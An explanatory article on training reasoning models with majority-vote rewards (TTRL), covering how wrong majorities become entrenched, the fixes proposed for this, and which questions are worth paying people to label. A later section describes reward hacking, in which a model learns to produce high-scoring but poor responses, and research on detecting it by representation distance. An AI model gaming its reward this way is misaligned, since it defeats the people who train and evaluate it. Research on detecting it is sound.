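Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. For reasoning models, the reward usually comes from comparing the final answer with a known correct one, so someone has to supply the correct answers. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote, in a method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a case in which it raised the accuracy of one model's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics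 problems. The method repeats this loop:

1. Sample several answers to a question.
2. Treat the most common answer as correct.
3. Give each sample a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Subtract the average reward, and update the model so that samples with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Sample again from the updated model.

Take the earlier model that gives the same wrong answer in 60% of samples and the right one in 40%. Of fifteen samples, nine are wrong and earn 1, and six are right and earn 0. Subtracting the average of 0.6 leaves +0.4 for each wrong sample and −0.6 for each right one. If the model simply stored a score for each answer, an update would raise the log-odds of the wrong answer by

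2 · η · p · (1 − p),

where p is its probability and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and votes that always split in proportion to the probabilities, training goes like this:

| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Chance that the right answer wins a vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 21% |
| 10 | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| 20 | 78% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 89% | 11% | under 0.01% |

After about 115 updates, the wrong answer reaches 95%. If the 60% answer had been correct, the same loop would have improved the model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states the general proposition that, under a majority reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

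### How often the majority is wrong

False majorities are much more common on hard questions. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the share of false majorities rose sharply with difficulty across three sets of mathematics problems. In Wilson and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the majority of 64 samples was wrong on about 25% of MATH-500 but on 66 of the 134 hardest problems, or 49%.

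Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes for about 17,000 mathematics problems in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. The models' accuracy rose at first, then fell steeply after the votes had become less accurate. Training stayed stable when the researchers gave zero weight to questions with a wrong majority, so the wrong majorities seem to have caused the fall.

Liao and colleagues tried to correct the votes with outside evidence. A second model turns each solution into a short program and runs it, and a solution that passes this check counts as five votes. If nine samples are wrong and six are right, and two of the right solutions pass but none of the wrong ones do, the right answer wins by 14 votes to 9 instead of losing by 9 to 6.

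With these checks, one small mathematics model scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, a hard 30-problem competition, compared with 15.8% when it trained on plain votes. The difference is only 1.5 problems, but checked votes did better in all 15 comparisons across models and datasets. On logic puzzles, training on plain votes lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training on checked votes raised it to 78.5%.

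However, the checks have to be good. When Liao and colleagues used a checking model with only 0.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain votes. This model often printed the answer it was supposed to check instead of computing one. Programs also can't check answers to most of the factual questions a company's customers ask.

### When an answer locks in

In the example, the wrong answer starts well ahead. When two answers start almost level, chance decides which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out the probabilities. If g is the gap between the two leading answers in log-odds, the runner-up wins with probability

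1 − Φ(g / (σ√η)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures the random variation in the votes. The formula is accurate for small steps. For two answers and fifteen samples per update, σ is about 0.40, and a step size of 0.1 gives:

| Leader's share at the start | Chance that the runner-up wins |
|---|---|
| 51% | 38% |
| 52% | 26% |
| 55% | 6% |
| 60% | under 0.1% |

A right answer that starts at 40% will therefore win some of the early votes but will almost never become the model's dominant answer. Smaller training steps further favor the answer that started ahead, because more votes average out before the gap between the answers widens.

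In a real network, the answers share weights, so an update that makes a third answer less likely can also reduce the probability of one of the two leading answers more than that of the other. A formula that ignored this effect fitted the results only when Hwang and colleagues multiplied the step size by 12 to 40. They therefore measured the effect in each network before training. On multiple-choice questions, their forecasts for three models were better at identifying the winning answers than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards.

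They counted a question as locked once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets they trained on for 300 steps, no other answer later overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 locked questions. Their models answered with a single token and no written reasoning, so longer answers may behave differently. But if lock-in is this hard to reverse, a correction has to come early, while the right answer still appears in some samples. The title of *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to this period.

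### Why discounting weak agreement is not enough

One response is to trust close votes less. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) does this in three ways. It divides the reward among all the answers, with more for the common ones. It penalizes every sample when no answer has enough votes. It also gives less weight to questions on which the original model's samples disagreed.

RESTRAIN improved on plain voting in both models tested. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 38.0% on six benchmarks before training, 42.2% after training on plain votes, 51.0% with RESTRAIN and 51.4% with correct labels. The other model averaged 30.6% with plain votes, 35.8% with RESTRAIN and 39.6% with correct labels. Much of the damage from plain voting may therefore come from weak majorities.

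No rule that uses only vote counts can distinguish a strong false majority from an equally strong correct one. If fourteen of fifteen samples give the same wrong answer, the counts are identical to those for a question the model gets right fourteen times out of fifteen. A rule that trusts strong agreement more will give the false majority almost full weight. Yu and colleagues also tested a method that trains only on questions with strong agreement, and it averaged 42.8%, barely better than plain voting.

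*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) treats the samples as a connected graph rather than only counting answers. This lets a correct minority win against a larger wrong group, but only up to a threshold derived in the paper. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the method improved accuracy by 21.7 percentage points, compared with 20.4 for plain voting.

### Why training on wrong votes can still work

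Each of these arguments is about a single question, but Wilson and colleagues object that a model learns from many questions at once. They calculated that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own reward caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The other questions caused the rest, so a wrong label does little harm unless many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

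Suppose a batch has 256 questions, 64 of them with a false majority, and each question pushes the weights by one unit. Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.022 between the pushes from correct labels on questions with correct majorities. That corresponds to a shared part of about 0.15 units per question, or 38 units over the batch. Sixty-four errors in unrelated directions add up to about √64, or 8 units. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 64 units and outweigh the useful signal.

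To test this, the researchers changed correct rewards to wrong ones, either at random or by a rule based on the length of the response. They then compared the direction of the resulting update with that of an update from correct rewards. After a correction for sampling noise, a value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions:

| Source of wrong rewards | Share of rewards that were wrong | Similarity of direction |
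|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random changes | 20% | 1.01 |
| Changes by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Changes by length | 31% | −0.13 |

Majority votes gave the same direction as correct labels, within the margin of error, on all five models tested. Training on other questions can also correct a wrong majority. In a run that used only votes, 66 hard problems started with a wrong majority. After 20 updates, 13 of them had a correct one, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. None of the 66 was meant to be in the training data.

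Correct labels still led to a better model than votes did. After 20 updates, majority accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct labels. The comparison of directions also left out every question on which all the samples were wrong, including those with self-consistent errors, because correct labels produce no update there.

Differences in training may explain why Wilson and colleagues saw no collapse. They trained for 20 updates on varied questions, while Wang and colleagues went through their questions twice, which took about 540 updates. Wilson and colleagues found that errors were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They expect voting to fail when a model sees the same questions repeatedly or when many questions share an error, such as one caused by a common misconception.

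### Choosing which agreed answers to label

A developer could buy human labels for some questions and use votes to settle the rest. The proposal is to apply those labels to questions where agreement is high but the answers lie far from verified cases. Discounting by vote count would not help on these questions, but distance might identify the ones where the model lacked similar training data.

Wang and colleagues provide a way to measure what a label would correct. They compute each sample's reward, minus the average and divided by the standard deviation, once with the vote and once with the true label. The correction value is the length of the difference between the two lists. For eight samples, it gives:

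| Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers | Correction value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 5.66 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 5.66 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single right sample is enough to give a label its maximum value, because the label then reverses the whole update. When all eight samples give the same wrong answer, the true label has no value for this kind of training, because every sample gets a reward of 0 and the model has no difference in reward to learn from. The proposal would therefore not help with self-consistent errors in the strict sense, unless the developer used the labels differently.

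One option is to draw more samples. If the model gives the right answer 3% of the time, a set of eight samples will include it 22% of the time, and a set of 64 will include it 86% of the time. Another option is to have a person write the correct answer and train the model to imitate it.

The timing of labeling matters for the same reason. If a model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time, all eight samples in a vote will agree on it 17% of the time. If it gives that answer 95% of the time, they will all agree 66% of the time. A developer who waits until agreement is nearly complete will often buy labels that no longer change anything, so "high agreement" would have to mean that a large majority of samples agree but some do not.

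Most of the labels would also confirm the vote. In the earlier budget example, 12% of the high-agreement answers far from verified cases were wrong, so 88 of every 100 labels would leave the update unchanged. The proposal could miss the most damaging errors. According to Wilson and colleagues, these are errors that many questions share, such as those caused by a misconception or a misleading cue, and they often lie close to verified cases.

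### The closest experiments

No published experiment seems to have chosen training labels by high agreement and distance from verified cases, so the proposal is untested. Wang and colleagues come closest, with a method called CARE that buys true labels for 20% of the questions. It trains two small classifiers on the model's representations, the spread of votes and the length of the answers. The first estimates whether the vote is right, and the second predicts the correction value. CARE keeps the most reliable votes, buys labels for the doubtful questions with the highest predicted value and drops the rest. These are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

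| Labels used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% with the least agreement | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

For two of the three models, labeling the questions with the least agreement was no better than labeling at random, which is some support for choosing questions another way. But CARE also drops doubtful questions from training, whereas the random and least-agreement methods kept training on the votes for every unlabeled question. Those two methods improved when Wang and colleagues removed the unlabeled questions, so the table overstates how much CARE gains from its choice of questions to label. CARE's classifiers also learn from labeled errors, which a plain distance score does not.

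Two other methods use labeled questions to decide which unlabeled ones to trust. *MemReward* (2026) labels a random 20% of the questions and passes their rewards on to similar questions through a graph. A simpler nearest-neighbor version came within 1.05 points of it with a 3-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing representations is impractical here because each question has its own answer. They instead trust unlabeled questions whose agreement changes during training in the same way as accuracy on labeled ones. With 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled questions, this method reached 42.6%, about 3 points more than training on the labeled questions alone. But agreement also rises steadily when a wrong majority answer becomes entrenched, so such an answer might pass this test.

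### Distance scores for reward models

For tasks without an exact answer, the training reward can come from a reward model instead of a vote. The language model can then learn to produce high-scoring responses that aren't good, which researchers call reward hacking. Such a response resembles a confident error, except that the reward model, rather than the language model, is overconfident.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that reward-hacked responses had unusually large Mahalanobis distances across four language models and 15 datasets. They first trained the reward model to discard information that didn't help predict people's preferences, then measured distance in the compressed representation that remained. They use the distance both as a penalty during training and to detect hacking. They count a response as hacked if fewer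 than 1% of ordinary responses should lie as far out, and they treat a rising share of such responses as a reason to stop training.

This is encouraging evidence that distance can reveal outputs with misleadingly high scores. However, the reference set consisted of the language model's responses before reinforcement learning, not comparisons that people had labeled. GPT-4 identified the hacked responses, and Miao and colleagues did not use distance to choose which responses people should judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues measured distance from a reward model's labeled training pairs, but they sent the distant pairs to a stronger model, not to people.

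### Distances that change during training

Every update changes the model's weights, and so changes the representation of the same question and answer. Suppose a new answer is 2 units from the nearest verified case, and training then moves both representations by 3 units in the same direction. The distance is still 2, but a developer who compares the answer's new representation with the verified case's old one could measure as much as 5. Every answer might then look far from the verified cases.

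The developer therefore has to recompute the reference vectors and the distance threshold, just as they would after switching to a new model. Doing this for 500 cases takes little compute, because the model only has to read them, while each update already requires it to write hundreds of new answers. Rechecking the answers that have changed is harder, but a program can often do it if the reviewers recorded the correct answer to each question.

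CARE handles the same problem by updating its classifiers after every step. Another option is to measure distance with a frozen copy of the original model. Yu and colleagues found that question weights from a frozen model worked better than ones they kept updating, perhaps because growing false agreement couldn't affect the frozen model. But a frozen copy can't show where training has created new errors. *DE-Venus* (2026) avoids the issue by selecting data before training begins, but a developer who did this could not respond to errors that appear later.

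To test the proposal, researchers could repeat one training run, choosing the same number of questions to label in four ways: at random from all questions, at random from high-agreement questions, from the high-agreement questions farthest from verified cases, and by a classifier like CARE's. All four versions should treat unlabeled questions identically, and each would need several runs because chance decides which answer wins a close vote. The most important comparison is between the second and third versions, which would show how much distance adds to agreement. Besides final accuracy, the researchers should count how many wrong majority answers each version corrects before training entrenches them.
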